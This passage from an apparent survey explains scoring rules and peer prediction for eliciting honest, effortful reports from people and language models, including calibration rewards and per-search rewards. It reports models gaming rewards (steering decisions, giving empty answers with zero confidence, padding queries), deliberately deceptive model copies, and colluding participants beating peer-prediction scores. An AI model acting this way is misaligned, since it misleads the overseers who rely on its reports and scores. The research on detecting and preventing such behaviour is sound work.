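When the only outcomes are success and failure, the expected value also reveals the probability, so the designer loses no information. The score is then an ordinary proper rule, except that the curve G must never fall as success becomes more likely. The quadratic rule breaks this condition because it gives the same score for certain failure as for certain success. Markets in which traders advise on a decision have the same problem (see "Markets that pay for new information").

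### Random exceptions and rival forecasters

A forecaster no longer gains by steering the decision if the designer sometimes takes the option that looks worse and adjusts the scores to compensate. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) studies such random choices. Suppose the designer uses the better-looking repair 90% of the time and the other 10%, and divides each score by the probability of the repair used. The forecast for the less likely repair then counts one time in ten, but ten times as much. On average, both forecasts count in full whichever repair looks better, so lying about either one lowers the forecaster's expected score.

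This method weakens the incentive for effort. If scores must stay between 0 and 1, dividing by 0.1 forces the designer to shrink both the rule and the information gain to a tenth of their size. If the exceptions happen 1% of the time, both shrink to a hundredth. The designer must also be willing to release some systems that the overseer considers dangerous. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists substitute outcomes as another remedy. For an AI system, the designer could score the overseer against a longer test in a closed environment, but the overseer would then have a reason to predict the test result instead of the system's behaviour after release.

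In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) avoids random choices by using two or more forecasters. With two forecasters, each receives their own accuracy score minus the other's. An easily predicted outcome raises both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains by steering the designer towards it. For each option, the designer believes the more favourable forecast.

In the repair example, suppose one forecaster claims that A has a 20% chance and the other honestly says 50%. The designer believes the 50% and uses A, and the first forecaster ends up 0.09 behind on average. If the first forecaster instead claims that B has a 60% chance, the designer uses B, and that forecaster ends up about 0.12 behind. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the designer takes the best action and both forecasters are honest about it. Unlike a share, this method does not require the designer to put a value on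 each outcome.

Hudson also tested the idea on small neural networks in a simulated environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Networks trained on an ordinary accuracy score learned to steer the decision. They predicted the outcome of the chosen action well but became less accurate overall, and the designer's payoff levelled off early. Competitive training prevented this steering and reduced it in networks that had already learned it. The training algorithm directly calculated how each forecast would change the decision, which pushed the networks towards steering much more strongly than training normally would.

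The proofs assume that the forecasters have the same information. If one knows more about repair A, it expects to win whenever the designer uses A, so it has a reason to promote that repair. With competition, a check still raises a forecaster's own score by the full information gain, but if both forecasters do equally good work, their scores cancel and neither is paid for the effort. The designer therefore has to add a fixed fee to keep them taking part.

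### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also affect the outcome directly. For example, a widely reported forecast of inflation may lead people to buy sooner, which pushes prices up. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models this effect as a shift in the event's probability towards the forecast. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and publishing a forecast moves that chance a quarter of the way towards the published number. A forecaster who reports 70% leaves the chance unchanged and expects a score of 0.790 under the quadratic rule. One who reports 80% raises the chance to 72.5% and expects a higher score, 0.795, because the exaggerated forecast makes the event more predictable.

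An honest forecast in this setting is one that the forecaster still believes after publishing it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, find that the report with the highest expected score is generally not honest. If the forecast's influence is limited, the designer can choose a rule that brings this report as close to honest as they like for yes-or-no questions, but this is impossible for questions with more than two outcomes.

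Sometimes no honest forecast exists because making any forecast would cause it to be wrong. For example, a forecast of many Covid-19 cases might lead to social distancing that prevents them, while a forecast of few might lead to no precautions and many cases. Boeken and colleagues recommend asking for two forecasts, one with distancing and one without. Both can be correct if the forecast affects cases only through the choice of policy. The forecaster may still try to steer that choice, so the designer again needs shares, random exceptions or rivals.

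Audits are another option. Chan adds an expected penalty that grows with the gap between the report and the true chance before publication. In the inflation-style example, a penalty of twice the squared gap lowers the forecaster's best report from 80% to 72%. Some exaggeration remains however large the penalty is, as long as the forecaster also receives a strictly proper score. If the designer replaces that score with a flat fee and keeps the penalty, the best report becomes 70%, the true chance before publication.

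This works only if an auditor can tell what the forecaster should have reported. Chan is also unsure how to impose audit costs on an AI system. A developer could deduct them from a training reward, but would still need the auditor to determine what the system should have reported. The flat fee gives the forecaster no reason to investigate, and the audit provides one only if it compares the report with what a careful investigation would have found, as the spot checks in "Keeping human raters and reward models attentive" do.

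## Scoring reports when no one knows the answer

A scoring rule compares a report with an outcome, but for many judgements the designer never learns the outcome. Nobody has an answer key for whether a long argument is sound or a review is fair, and an AI system's work may be too hard for anyone available to verify. Peer prediction instead scores a report by how it relates to reports from other people or models. The idea is that two people who examine the same thing carefully will tend to report related findings.

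Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed the original method in 2005, and *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) explains how it works. Each checker reports a finding. The designer uses that finding to predict another checker's report, then scores the prediction with a proper scoring rule once the other report arrives.

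Suppose two checkers examine the same answer, which is equally likely to be flawed or sound. Each gets the right verdict 80% of the time after a careful read, and their mistakes are independent. A checker who finds a flaw should expect the other to report one with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The designer therefore treats "flawed" as a 0.68 prediction that the other checker will report a flaw, treats "sound" as a 0.32 prediction, and uses the quadratic rule to score the prediction against the other checker's report. If the other checker reads carefully and reports honestly, a checker who does the same scores 0.782 on average. One who reads and then reports the opposite scores 0.653, and one who guesses without reading scores 0.718. Honesty and effort both raise the expected score, even though nobody learns whether the answer was flawed.

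Game theorists call this an equilibrium, because neither checker can do better by changing behaviour alone. Another equilibrium is for both checkers to always report "flawed", which scores each of them 0.898 without reading anything. Kong and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no reports, the designer can choose the scoring rule and adjust the payments so that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium. To do this, the designer must know how likely each report is and how closely two reports are related. Kong and colleagues also often assume that one report is more likely than the other. At even odds, two checkers who always report the opposite of what they find look exactly like an honest pair.

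Real participants may not behave as the theory predicts. Kong and colleagues describe an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, in which people reported truthfully more often for a flat fee than for peer prediction payments. The participants did not have to work for their information, so the experiment did not test effort. The experimenters also told them about the payments but not why honesty was a good strategy.

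### Subtracting agreement that means nothing

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, use several tasks so that the designer no longer needs to know these probabilities. Two checkers examine one answer in common, and each also examines answers that the other does not see. In the simplest version, a checker's reward for the shared answer is

The score adds 1 point if the two checkers' verdicts on the shared answer match, and subtracts 1 point if the first checker's verdict on a second answer matches the other checker's verdict on a third.

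The subtraction removes the agreement that would occur even if the checkers were looking at unrelated things. Two careful checkers agree on the shared answer 68% of the time and on unrelated answers 50% of the time, so each scores 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 on average. A checker who guesses agrees half the time in both cases and averages 0. Two checkers who say "sound" about everything always agree, so each scores 1 − 1 = 0.

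More generally, if the checkers are right with probabilities p and q, and a share m of the answers is flawed, the average reward is

2(2p − 1)(2q − 1)m(1 − m).

(The simplified formula in the paper omits the factor of 2.) If the second checker guesses, q is 0.5 and the first earns nothing, however carefully they read. Everyone guessing is therefore still an equilibrium, although Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that no equilibrium gives a higher reward than full effort and honesty. The reward also shrinks when flaws are rare, to 0.065 if 10% of answers are flawed and 0.007 if 1% are.

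A few trustworthy checkers can rule out an equilibrium in which everyone guesses. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that full effort becomes essentially the only equilibrium if there is any chance that a task's other checker is honest and more accurate than a coin toss. But the payments may have to be very large. If one checker in twenty reads carefully and the rest guess, a careful read is worth only 0.009.

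Even when everyone makes the effort, the incentive is weaker than with a known answer. The rewards run from −1 to 1, so the careful read is worth 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.30 under the V-shaped rule when the designer knew the answer.

### When a shortcut pays more than the work

Suppose half the answers are long and half are short, and both checkers call every long answer "sound" and every short one "flawed". They always agree on the shared answer and agree on unrelated answers half the time, so each earns 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. This is nearly three times the reward for real work, and it takes almost no effort. If length has nothing to do with soundness, a checker who starts reading carefully will agree with the other only half the time, and their reward falls to 0. Subtracting the agreement on unrelated answers cannot prevent this, because length varies from answer to answer,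 just as quality does.

Experts face a similar problem. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, ask which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. An expert whose pay depends on matching other people's answers may therefore earn more by saying Florida.

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that no mechanism can guarantee that checkers do best by making an effort if it uses only their reports and is designed without knowing how those reports are distributed. For any finding that takes effort, there could be a feature that takes no effort to observe and has exactly the same statistical pattern across checkers. The mechanism must pay the same for both, so checkers who report the effortless feature are better off by the effort they save.

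If the designer can establish some of the true answers, the simplest remedy is to spot-check a random share of reports against a trusted verdict and pay a flat sum for the rest. Suppose a correct verdict scores 1 on a spot-checked answer and reading costs the checker 0.10. Reading raises the average score on a spot-checked answer from 0.5 to 0.8, so if the designer spot-checks just over a third of the answers, each checker does best to read carefully, whatever the others do.

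In this example, using peer prediction on the unchecked answers increases the number of spot checks needed. If the designer replaces the flat sum with Dasgupta and Ghosh's reward, judging by length earns 0.50, and honest work earns more than that only if the designer checks at least 68% of the answers. Scaling down the peer reward brings this share closer to a third, but never below it. Gao and colleagues prove a similar result for all the mechanisms they knew of that work without prior knowledge of the reports. They add that a peer-grading system with spot checks and flat pay worked well in a large class over three years.

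Dasgupta and Ghosh had rejected random checks as very wasteful at the scale needed. Their disagreement with Gao and colleagues is partly about what the designer is trying to save. In Gao and colleagues' model, rewards are grades or points that the designer can give out freely, and the designer wants to use as few trusted verdicts as possible.

### Paying only for what the shortcut misses

Kong and Schoenebeck's remedy assumes that people who work carefully also know what a careless person would say. The designer asks for the observations that take little effort as well as the careful verdict, and compares verdicts only among answers for which those observations match. In the example, the designer compares long answers only with other long answers. Two checkers who judge by length then agree on unrelated answers as often as on shared ones, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. Careful readers still earn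 0.18.

The remaining information may be very small. In one of Kong and Schoenebeck's examples, graders can observe an essay's length, the quality of its writing and the quality of its content. The mutual information with another grader's observations is 0.693 for a grader who looks only at length, 0.919 for one who also looks at the writing, and 0.931 for one who judges all three, so judging the content adds only about 1%.

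To make that last step worthwhile for the most efficient graders, the designer has to multiply the reward for information about content by about 424 and the reward for information about writing by 0.56. A bounded score leaves little room for such multipliers. The designer must also know what the shortcuts are, or learn them from a large number of tasks. If checkers can coordinate on a feature the designer has missed, such as a confident tone, the shortcut becomes worthwhile again.

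*Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) applies the same remedy to academic reviews, because low-effort reviews may be systematically biased as well as noisier. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* removes the reward for one known shortcut in written reviews, which is relying on the paper's abstract. A language model estimates how much one review helps to predict another, and the score counts only the help beyond what the abstract provides. The model first rewrites the reviews in a standard style, so that shared phrasing counts for less. On reviews from ICLR, a machine learning conference, human reviews scored higher on average than GPT-4's, which scored higher than GPT-3.5's. Subtracting the abstract's contribution widened the gap between human and AI reviews. Nobody had written these reviews to earn a high score, so the experiment did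 not test how people would respond to the incentive.

### Spot check equivalence

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, object that Gao and colleagues fix the payment for each checked answer. A designer who can pay more per check needs fewer checks, so the number of checks alone is a poor basis for comparing mechanisms. Xu and colleagues instead rate a mechanism by its spot check equivalence, the share of tasks that a spot-checking designer would have to verify to motivate effort equally well. A mechanism rated 1 motivates effort as well as verifying every task, and one rated 0 does no better than paying at random.

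In a simple version of the calculation for the two careful checkers, Dasgupta and Ghosh's reward makes a careful read worth 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The designer could get the same incentive by applying the V-shaped rule to 30% of the answers and paying a flat sum for the rest, so the equivalence is about 0.3.

The full measure also accounts for noise. It is the amount of prize money the designer needs to bring about a given level of effort in a tournament, where people earn more the higher their scores rank. Xu and colleagues show that two simpler statistics can serve as proxies for this amount. One is how much the average score responds to effort, relative to its random variation. The other is the correlation between people's scores and the true quality of their work.

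In one simulation, 50 workers each labelled 50 tasks, with four possible labels per task. When everyone's effort was 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, simple payments for agreement motivated workers better than checking 60% of the tasks. Payments based on mutual information did slightly worse than checking 50%. When everyone made little effort, the payments motivated workers only as well as checking a small share of the tasks, because the other workers' labels were mostly noise.

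However, the simulated workers always reported honestly, and their labels became more random as they made less effort. They never coordinated on a shortcut. This may explain why paying for simple agreement did so well, although it is the easiest payment rule to exploit. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that Gao and colleagues' objection is still strong wherever workers can all easily observe some feature other than the one they are asked to judge. For instance, people who label chatbot answers can tell more easily whether an answer sounds authoritative than whether it is true.

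### Peer prediction with a weak expert

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. Several models, called participants, answer the same question and explain their reasoning. Each comparison then involves three roles:

- The source is the participant that receives the score.
- The target is a participant whose answer serves as the outcome to predict.
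- The expert is a separate model, possibly a much weaker one, that estimates the probability of the target's answer with and without seeing the source's answer.

The source's score is

ln(probability of the target's answer, given the source's answer) − ln(probability of the target's answer).

A source therefore scores well if its answer helps the expert predict the target's answer. Every participant takes a turn as source and as target, and the scores are added up. The expert also receives a logarithmic score for its predictions, so a developer could train it to be honest too, though the experiments did not include this training.

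In the example with two careful checkers, an ideal expert starts with a probability of 0.5 that the target will give the same verdict as the source, and raises it to 0.68 after seeing the source's verdict. The source gains 0.307 if the target agrees and loses 0.446 if not, for an average of 0.066. Two checkers who judge by length would average ln 2, or 0.693, more than ten times as much. The logarithmic score therefore does not remove the problem of shared features that take little effort to judge.

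Qiu and colleagues' first theorem adapts an earlier result by Schoenebeck and Yu. If all participants and experts share the same prior about how everyone's answers are related, honest answers and honest probabilities form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium has a higher average payoff for anyone. This does not contradict Gao and colleagues, because each participant in the theorem has only one private answer to report or distort, and no second feature that it could report with less effort.

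The second theorem allows participants and experts to have different priors, as long as they draw them independently from the same distribution. It also assumes a limit I on how strongly one answer can bear on another, and a limit L on how far the priors can differ. With probability at least 1 − δ, nobody can then gain more than ε by being the only one to deviate from honesty, provided that the numbers of participants and experts are each at least

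(16(I + L)/ε) × ln((I + L)/ε + k/δ),

where k is the number of possible answers. For a question with four possible answers, setting I = L = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 gives about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts. Smaller groups may also work, since the theorem gives a sufficient number and not a necessary one. Unlike the first theorem, this one does not show that honesty pays at least as much as every other equilibrium.

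### Training and testing the models

The training experiment used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, as participants. One copy had instructions to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which has 135 million parameters. The questions came from a set of 37,079 covering 85 subjects, and the method did not use the correct answers.

Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8B model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer prediction score. This restored most of the lost accuracy. For comparison, they repeated the second step with a language model that judged the quality of each answer directly. Peer prediction with the 0.135B expert restored more accuracy than either a judge of the same size or a 7B judge.

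Qiu and colleagues also tested how well each method's scores distinguished honest from deceptive participants. Judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction improved as the gap widened, and still worked when the participants were over 100 times the size of the expert. They suggest that a strong expert can work out the likely answer alone but a weak one has to rely on the source, so a source that misleads a weak expert does more damage to its predictions and is scored lower. The pattern also appeared with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without being told to deceive.

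The advantage of weak experts varied. With a 0.36B expert and participants of 3B to 7B, the honest participant scored higher than its deceptive copy on 72% to 80% of questions. But with a 3B expert and 7B participants from the same family, it did so on only 44%.

Another test measured the correlation between each method's scores and whether the participants' answers were correct:

| Size of expert or judge | 0.135B | 0.36B | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
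|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Model as judge | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that such correlations are bound to be low, because the scores vary continuously while an answer is either right or wrong. This does not explain why the correlation for peer prediction becomes negative with larger experts. The participants in this test had 0.5B to 8B parameters, so a 7B expert was about as large as the largest of them. The method therefore looks most useful when no judge of comparable strength is available. Its reliability also depends on the subject. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

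Collusion is largely an open problem. Both theorems cover only one participant deviating at a time. In a test with four participants and a 7B expert, deceptive answers scored worse than honest ones when one participant was deceptive, but better when two or three were. With a 0.36B expert, honest answers usually still scored better, although the results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive.

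These experiments measured truthfulness and resistance to deception, but not how much effort models put into finding the answer. In the theorems, each participant already has its answer, and in the experiments no model had to decide whether a search, a test or longer reasoning was worth the effort. Larger models tended to score higher, with Llama 405B ahead of 70B and 70B ahead of 8B. This suggests that the score rewards ability, but not that it would lead any one model to work harder.

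### Why copies make poor peers

Peer prediction works best when the participants have nothing in common except the thing they examine. Xu and colleagues explicitly assume this in their 2026 comparison of text scores, treating the text under evaluation and the reference text as independent for any given task. Copies of one model are likely to violate this assumption, because they have the same training and so tend to make the same mistakes.

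If two copies always give the same verdict, and half of their verdicts are "flawed", Dasgupta and Ghosh's reward is 0.50 whether the copies are right 80% of the time or 50%. Checking may lower a copy's reward. Suppose both copies have the same first impression, which is right 60% of the time. If one copy investigates and reaches an independent verdict that is right 80% of the time, it agrees with the other only 56% of the time, and its reward falls from 0.50 to 0.06.

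Copies of a model can converge on a shortcut without communicating, because they tend to respond to the same question in the same way, whereas people have to agree on a shortcut or happen to choose the same one. If a developer trains a single model in every role, each update changes every copy, so a habit that increases agreement spreads to all of them at once.

Qiu and colleagues' training experiment did not test this risk because it used a fixed set of scored answers, so the model could not repeatedly adjust its answers and discover what its copies would agree on. A separate test used equal numbers of honest and deceptive versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. Weaker experts again did better, which suggests that the method does more than reward similarity to a majority of copies.

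Models from different families should make better peers, though they may still share errors if they learned from similar text. Access to different evidence would also help, but only if it leads the models to make different mistakes. To find an error that all of them share, the designer needs some true answers. ("Keeping human raters and reward models attentive" covers how many answers to check and whether to plant known errors, and "Markets that pay for new information" covers self-resolving markets, which also pay out without a known answer.)

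## Training AI models with scores that pay for checking

A language model can check an answer by reasoning for longer, searching for evidence or running a test. In training, it has a reason to hold back on this effort only if the developer penalises or limits it. Limits are common. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), for example, allows 1,536 tokens (short pieces of text) per response on one set of questions and 4,096 on another. Longer reasoning has no drawback until a response nears the limit, when more checking leaves fewer tokens for the answer.

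A developer therefore needs to know how much the reward pays for checking, because a limit or a deduction can outweigh a small gain.

### What each reward pays for

The usual reward for questions with known answers is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model's answer is right with probability p, the average reward is p, and the model's stated confidence makes no difference. Damani and colleagues' calibration reward asks for both an answer and a confidence q, and pays

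x − (q − x)²

where x is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the penalty from the quadratic rule, so the model does best to state its true confidence. With q = p, the average reward is

p − [p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p²] = p − p(1 − p) = p².

Damani and colleagues also tested a reward that pays 0.5 for "I don't know", 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that chooses well between answering and abstaining earns p or 0.5, whichever is larger. The three rewards value improvements very differently:

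| Improvement | Right or wrong: p | Calibration: p² | 0.5 for "I don't know": max(p, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise p from 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Raise p from 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Settle whether a 50% answer is right | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The last row describes a check that shows whether the answer is right but does not supply a better one. Under the right-or-wrong reward, the model earns 0.5 on average with or without the check, because it has no other answer to submit. Under the calibration reward, it can use the check to state 100% confidence when the answer is right and 0% when it is wrong. It then earns 1 or 0, for an average of 0.5, compared with 0.25 if it had stated 50%.

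A right-or-wrong reward does encourage checks that lead to corrections. Suppose that whenever the check finds an error, the model can offer a second answer that is right half the time. The check then raises the expected reward by 0.25 under the right-or-wrong reward and by 0.375 under the calibration reward.

The calibration reward gives little incentive to improve on hard questions. Raising p from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the average reward, a tenth of what it adds under the right-or-wrong reward. A developer could correct this by giving 2 points for a right answer instead of 1, which makes the average reward p² + p. Raising p from 0.2 to 0.3 then adds 0.15, and the check that settles a 50% answer still adds 0.25.

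The calibration reward also runs from −1 to 1, twice the range of the other two. On a 0-to-1 scale, the check would raise the reward by 0.125, and the improvement from 0.8 to 0.9 would raise it by 0.085, less than under the right-or-wrong reward. The calibration reward's advantage is therefore that it rewards a model for knowing whether an answer is right, but it does not give a stronger incentive to get answers right.

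Training can pick up this advantage easily. Damani and colleagues' algorithm draws 32 responses to each question and compares each response's reward with the group's average. Suppose all 32 give the same answer, but only some include the check. If the answer is right, the checked responses earn 1 and the others, which state 50% confidence, earn 0.75. If it is wrong, the checked responses earn 0 and the others earn −0.25. Checking adds 0.25 either way, so luck does not obscure the benefit. But the algorithm can reinforce checking only if some responses already include it by chance.

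### Why the penalty needs a limit

A model trained with a confidence penalty but no reward for correctness can get a perfect score by giving nonsense answers with zero confidence. If the model reports its true probability p of being right, the squared penalty alone averages −p(1 − p), which is 0 both when the answer is certainly right and when it is certainly wrong. The quadratic rule caused the same problem when forecasters could influence decisions, and the solution is again to ensure that the expected score never falls as success becomes more likely. Adding 1 point for a right answer does this by making the expected score p², which rises with p.

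The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so adding 1 point does not fix it. With honest confidence, the average reward becomes

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

An answer the model knows is wrong earns 0, while an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. An honest attempt scores higher than a deliberately wrong answer only if it has at least a 65% chance of being right. A bonus of 5 points would lower that threshold to about 2%, but no finite bonus removes it. Damani and colleagues prove that if the penalty is bounded, a large enough bonus always removes the threshold.

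They tested this prediction on a toy task. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, saw up to five draws from a lottery with five possible outcomes and had to predict the next draw. The prompt said it could give an invalid answer with confidence 0 if it was really unsure. With the logarithmic penalty, the model gave the invalid answer nearly every time, and its accuracy fell to zero. It made real predictions with the squared penalty and was right 34.4% of the time.

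Training the same model with the logarithmic penalty on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs, did not cause a collapse. Accuracy was 59.5%, slightly below the 62.1% with the squared penalty. The formula still favours a deliberately wrong answer on many hard questions, but the model did not learn that strategy. One likely reason is that the HotpotQA prompt, unlike the toy prompt, did not suggest it.

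A prompt is not always necessary, though. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on HotpotQA with only the squared penalty and no reward for correctness, its accuracy fell to zero as it learned to output empty or trivial answers with confidence 0. They could prevent this by applying the penalty only to the part of the response that discusses and states the confidence, so that training no longer changed the answers.

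### What calibration training achieved

In the main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions or 15,000 mathematics problems. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA training questions. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence.

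| Training questions | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other kinds of questions | Calibration error on other kinds of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | Calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Right or wrong | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | Calibration | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

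The calibration reward made stated confidence much more accurate, with little or no drop in the number of right answers. The right-or-wrong reward made calibration on other kinds of questions worse than before training, when the error was 0.40 to 0.45. Two other models showed the same pattern on HotpotQA, but the improvement was smaller for the newer Qwen3-8B (from 0.36 to 0.23) than for OLMo-2 (from 0.38 to 0.09).

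A model can be well calibrated without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that was right 62% of the time and always stated 62% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, with an average squared error of about 0.235. The model trained on HotpotQA with the calibration reward had an average squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.37 under the right-or-wrong reward. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from the model learning its average accuracy. Only about 0.025 came from distinguishing between questions, which is the part that checking can improve.

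The calibration-trained model also wrote more, using 249 tokens per HotpotQA response instead of 92. Most of the extra text was an analysis of possible errors, which the model wrote after its answer. Under the prompt, the model had to list doubts without suggesting fixes, so this check could not supply a better answer.

Damani and colleagues added or removed the analysis after training to separate its effect from that of the reward. Without the analysis, the calibration-trained model used 113 tokens and its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09. When they asked the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward to write an analysis, it used 224 tokens and its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The reward therefore produced most of the improvement. But the required format included an analysis, so the experiment did not test whether a model would choose to check its work, or how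 much it would check if each token reduced the reward.

A reward of 0.5 for "I don't know" produced the same accuracy as the calibration reward, but a calibration error of 0.31. This reward teaches a model only whether its confidence is above or below one half. Damani and colleagues add that a model may stop attempting hard questions once it learns to abstain, which fits the zero in the table for raising p from 0.2 to 0.3.

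### Several answers at once

Some questions have more than one good answer, and a doctor may want to see several possible diagnoses. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends the calibration reward to such cases. The model gives several different answers in one response, with a confidence for each. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the confidences.

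The reward adds up the right answers but averages the penalties, so knowing whether an answer is right becomes less valuable. With three answers, finding out whether a 50% answer is right is worth 0.083 instead of 0.25, while finding another right answer is still worth a full point. This version therefore rewards searching for alternatives more than checking them.

Puri and colleagues compared two models trained with calibration rewards, one that gave three answers in a single response and one that gave a single answer and was run three times. On medical cases, the three-answer model gave more correct diagnoses on average (0.77 versus 0.65) and used fewer tokens (510 versus 1,378). On programming tasks, it wrote more distinct correct programs on average (1.38 versus 0.89) with about half as many tokens. Its top answer was more accurate than the single-answer model's in programming (48% versus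 27%) but less accurate in medicine (43% versus 55%).

On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, the calibration error of the top answer rose from 0.13 to 0.31. The model's three confidences tended to add up to 1, although the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. Lower confidences would have earned a higher reward. Puri and colleagues note that training could in principle have corrected this, but it did not.

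### Paying for useful searches

A reward for the final answer gives the same credit to every step that led to it. If a model makes one excellent search and two useless ones before answering correctly, training reinforces all three. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IG-Search*, instead give each search its own reward. They measure how likely the model is to produce the known right answer after reading the documents it found, and compare this with the average after reading random documents from other questions. The reward is

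ln(probability with the documents found) − average of ln(probability with random documents).

In one example, the model has to name the father of the father of modern experimental psychology. A good search raised its probability for each token of the right answer, Maximilian Wundt, from about 3% to 16%, for a reward of 1.72. The reward is the answer's logarithmic score after the search minus its score before, so it measures how much the search added to the model's knowledge of the answer. Only the words of the search query receive this reward, and the rest of the response still receives the reward for the final answer.

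A 3-billion-parameter model averaged 43.0% accuracy across seven sets of questions with the search reward and 40.3% without it. With the reward, the model averaged 1.3 searches on simple questions, compared with 2.0 for a similar model without the reward. It searched slightly more on questions that required several facts, averaging 2.4 searches compared with 2.3. More effort on every question would have been wasteful, because a second search on a simple question added very little information.

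Liang and colleagues needed several adjustments to get this result:

- **Weaker penalties.** A search that lowers the probability of the right answer loses only a tenth of the measured amount. With full penalties, the model learned to avoid searching, and accuracy fell to 39.1%.
- **No reward for small changes.** One search about the Eiffel Tower found the right completion date, 1889, but also mentioned 1887. This lowered the model's probability for the right answer from about 84% to 66%, even though the search was a good one.
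- **No extra reward for long queries.** The reward for a search is divided by the length of the query. When Liang and colleagues removed this adjustment, the model wrote unnecessarily long queries to collect more reward, and accuracy fell to 40.8%.

Under the weaker penalties, a model could gain reward from searches that only add noise. If a search is equally likely to raise or lower the score by 1, its average reward is 0 with full penalties but 0.45 with the weaker ones.

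*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared four training methods under the same conditions and found less benefit from a similar reward. The version tested scores each search by the change in the model's probability of the right answer since the previous step, much as a market scoring rule pays each trader. With Qwen3-8B, it produced 49.1% accuracy and 2.99 searches per question, while a plain right-or-wrong reward produced 49.5% and 1.72. The extra searches were often redundant. In a separate test, 40% of the retrieved documents had already come up, compared with 4% under the right-or-wrong reward.

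Zhao and colleagues suggest that the search reward dominates when the final answer is wrong, since the model can then get reward only by searching more. With a weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, the search reward lowered accuracy from 45.5% to 29.7%, probably because that model's probabilities were a poor measure of what it had learned. Zhao and colleagues did not test Liang and colleagues' version, so it is unclear whether its adjustments would have prevented these problems.

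Another method in the comparison discounts the reward for steps further from the end of the response. This indirectly penalizes searching, because a short response loses less to the discount. The model made only 1.62 searches per question, but each one found more of the relevant documents. Accuracy was 47.2%, slightly lower than with the right-or-wrong reward.

Allowing more searches did not help either. Under most of the methods, accuracy was about 5% lower with a limit of 32 searches than with a limit of 4, even though a higher limit cannot make the best possible policy worse. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to unstable training on long tasks, and note that their questions rarely require more than eight searches.

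The evidence available to the model mattered more than the choice of reward. Zhao and colleagues found that a widely used copy of Wikipedia lacked documents needed for 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions, so a model could not find the answers by searching it. During training, a model given the right-or-wrong reward still answered 1,697 of those questions correctly at least once, from memory or by guessing, and earned the full reward for it. Adding the missing documents raised accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points.

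Some developers reward models directly for searching. *SIGHT* (2026) adds 0.1 to the reward for the answer if the model searches at all, and gives 0.2 for a wrong answer if the evidence the model extracted contains the right one. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists methods that reward repeated attempts or extra search calls. A bonus for activity can get a model to try searching, which gives training some searches to reinforce. But it rewards the effort of searching even when the search finds nothing useful.

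### Promising a model a reward

Unlike a training reward, a reward promised in a prompt does not change the model and only adds text to its input. People often work harder when promised payment, so several researchers have tested whether language models do too.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as different policies or saving the lives of different animals. Each model's choices were consistent enough to rank the outcomes. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated texts from Chinese. The researchers told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Other models judged the work without being told which outcome had been promised.

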